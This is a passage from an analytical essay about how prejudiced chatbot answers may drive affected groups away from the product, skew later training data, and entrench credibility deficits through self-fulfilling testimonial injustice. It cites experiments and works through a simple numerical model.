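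A more drastic response is to stop using chatbots. *Prejudiced interactions with large language models (LLMs) reduce trustworthiness and behavioral intentions* (Petzel and Sowerby, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants saw exchanges with ChatGPT, some of which contained racial or gender disparities in salary. Black Americans and women rated chatbots as less trustworthy after seeing the prejudiced exchanges than after seeing unbiased ones, and this lower trust accounted for a weaker intention to use them. White Americans were more likely to use chatbots when the prejudice confirmed their own implicit racial biases, and men's intentions followed a similar pattern for gender.

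If people acted on these intentions, the remaining users would be more comfortable with prejudiced answers than those who had left. A company that trained its next model on users' ratings would be relying on a skewed group, even if it never used synthetic data. But Petzel and Sowerby measured intentions, and many people keep using products they distrust, especially if an employer expects it. Companies could compare how long different groups keep using a chatbot after bad experiences, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

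Wyllie and colleagues use the term "disparity amplification" for cases in which a group drops out of the data because models serve it badly. They simulated this by letting each classifier's predictions determine the mix of people in the next batch of human data. Adding human data slowed the models' collapse but also brought the effects of the group's withdrawal into the training set.

Human writing may therefore correct the gap less reliably than it does in the simple model, because *h* can change. It could rise if the people who would have contradicted a prejudice write less, or if other readers learn the prejudice from chatbots and repeat it. The eventual gap is proportional to *h*. If *h* rose from 10 to 15, the gap with *a* = 1.2 and 30 per cent synthetic data would settle at 16.4 points instead of 10.9, a larger change than the synthetic data causes by itself.

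People who give up on chatbots may still write elsewhere on the web. Crawlers can collect what they write there for training data, although the chatbot company loses their ratings and conversations. Their leaving is a problem for later models mainly when developers rely on what users write in the product, or when the people who leave also stop speaking in public.

### Credibility deficits that come true

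Treating a person as less credible can also change how reliable they are. *Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice* (2025) points out that philosophers have mostly studied credibility deficits based on false beliefs about the speaker. It draws on research into labour-market discrimination to describe cases in which a deficit changes the speaker's circumstances until the belief becomes true.

Suppose managers doubt a young engineer's judgement because she is a woman, and give her only routine work. Five years later, she has made fewer difficult decisions than her male colleagues, and her opinion on them deserves less weight. On a scale of 100, she might have started out deserving credibility *w* of 80 and receiving credibility *c* of 60. If lack of practice lowers *w* to 60, the deficit *w* − *c* falls from 20 to zero. An auditor who compared her managers' trust in her with her current record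 would find nothing wrong.

A model trained on the managers' reports could continue the process. If it ranked her below her colleagues for the next difficult project, its prediction might be accurate, and acting on that prediction would deprive her of still more practice. Coady's point about education also applies here, because her low credibility now fits the evidence even though the evidence has an unjust cause. Retraining the model on more recent records would only increase the confidence of its predictions.

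*Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice* focuses especially on the damage to people's trust in their own judgement. A chatbot could cause some of this damage directly. If a lifelike chatbot makes a woman more inclined to believe that women are bad at mathematics, she may avoid the subject, or give way to a colleague when she is right. The experiments with lifelike chatbots measured only what women believed, not whether they later acted in these ways. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for months or years, first measuring how reliable they were before anyone began to discount what they said.
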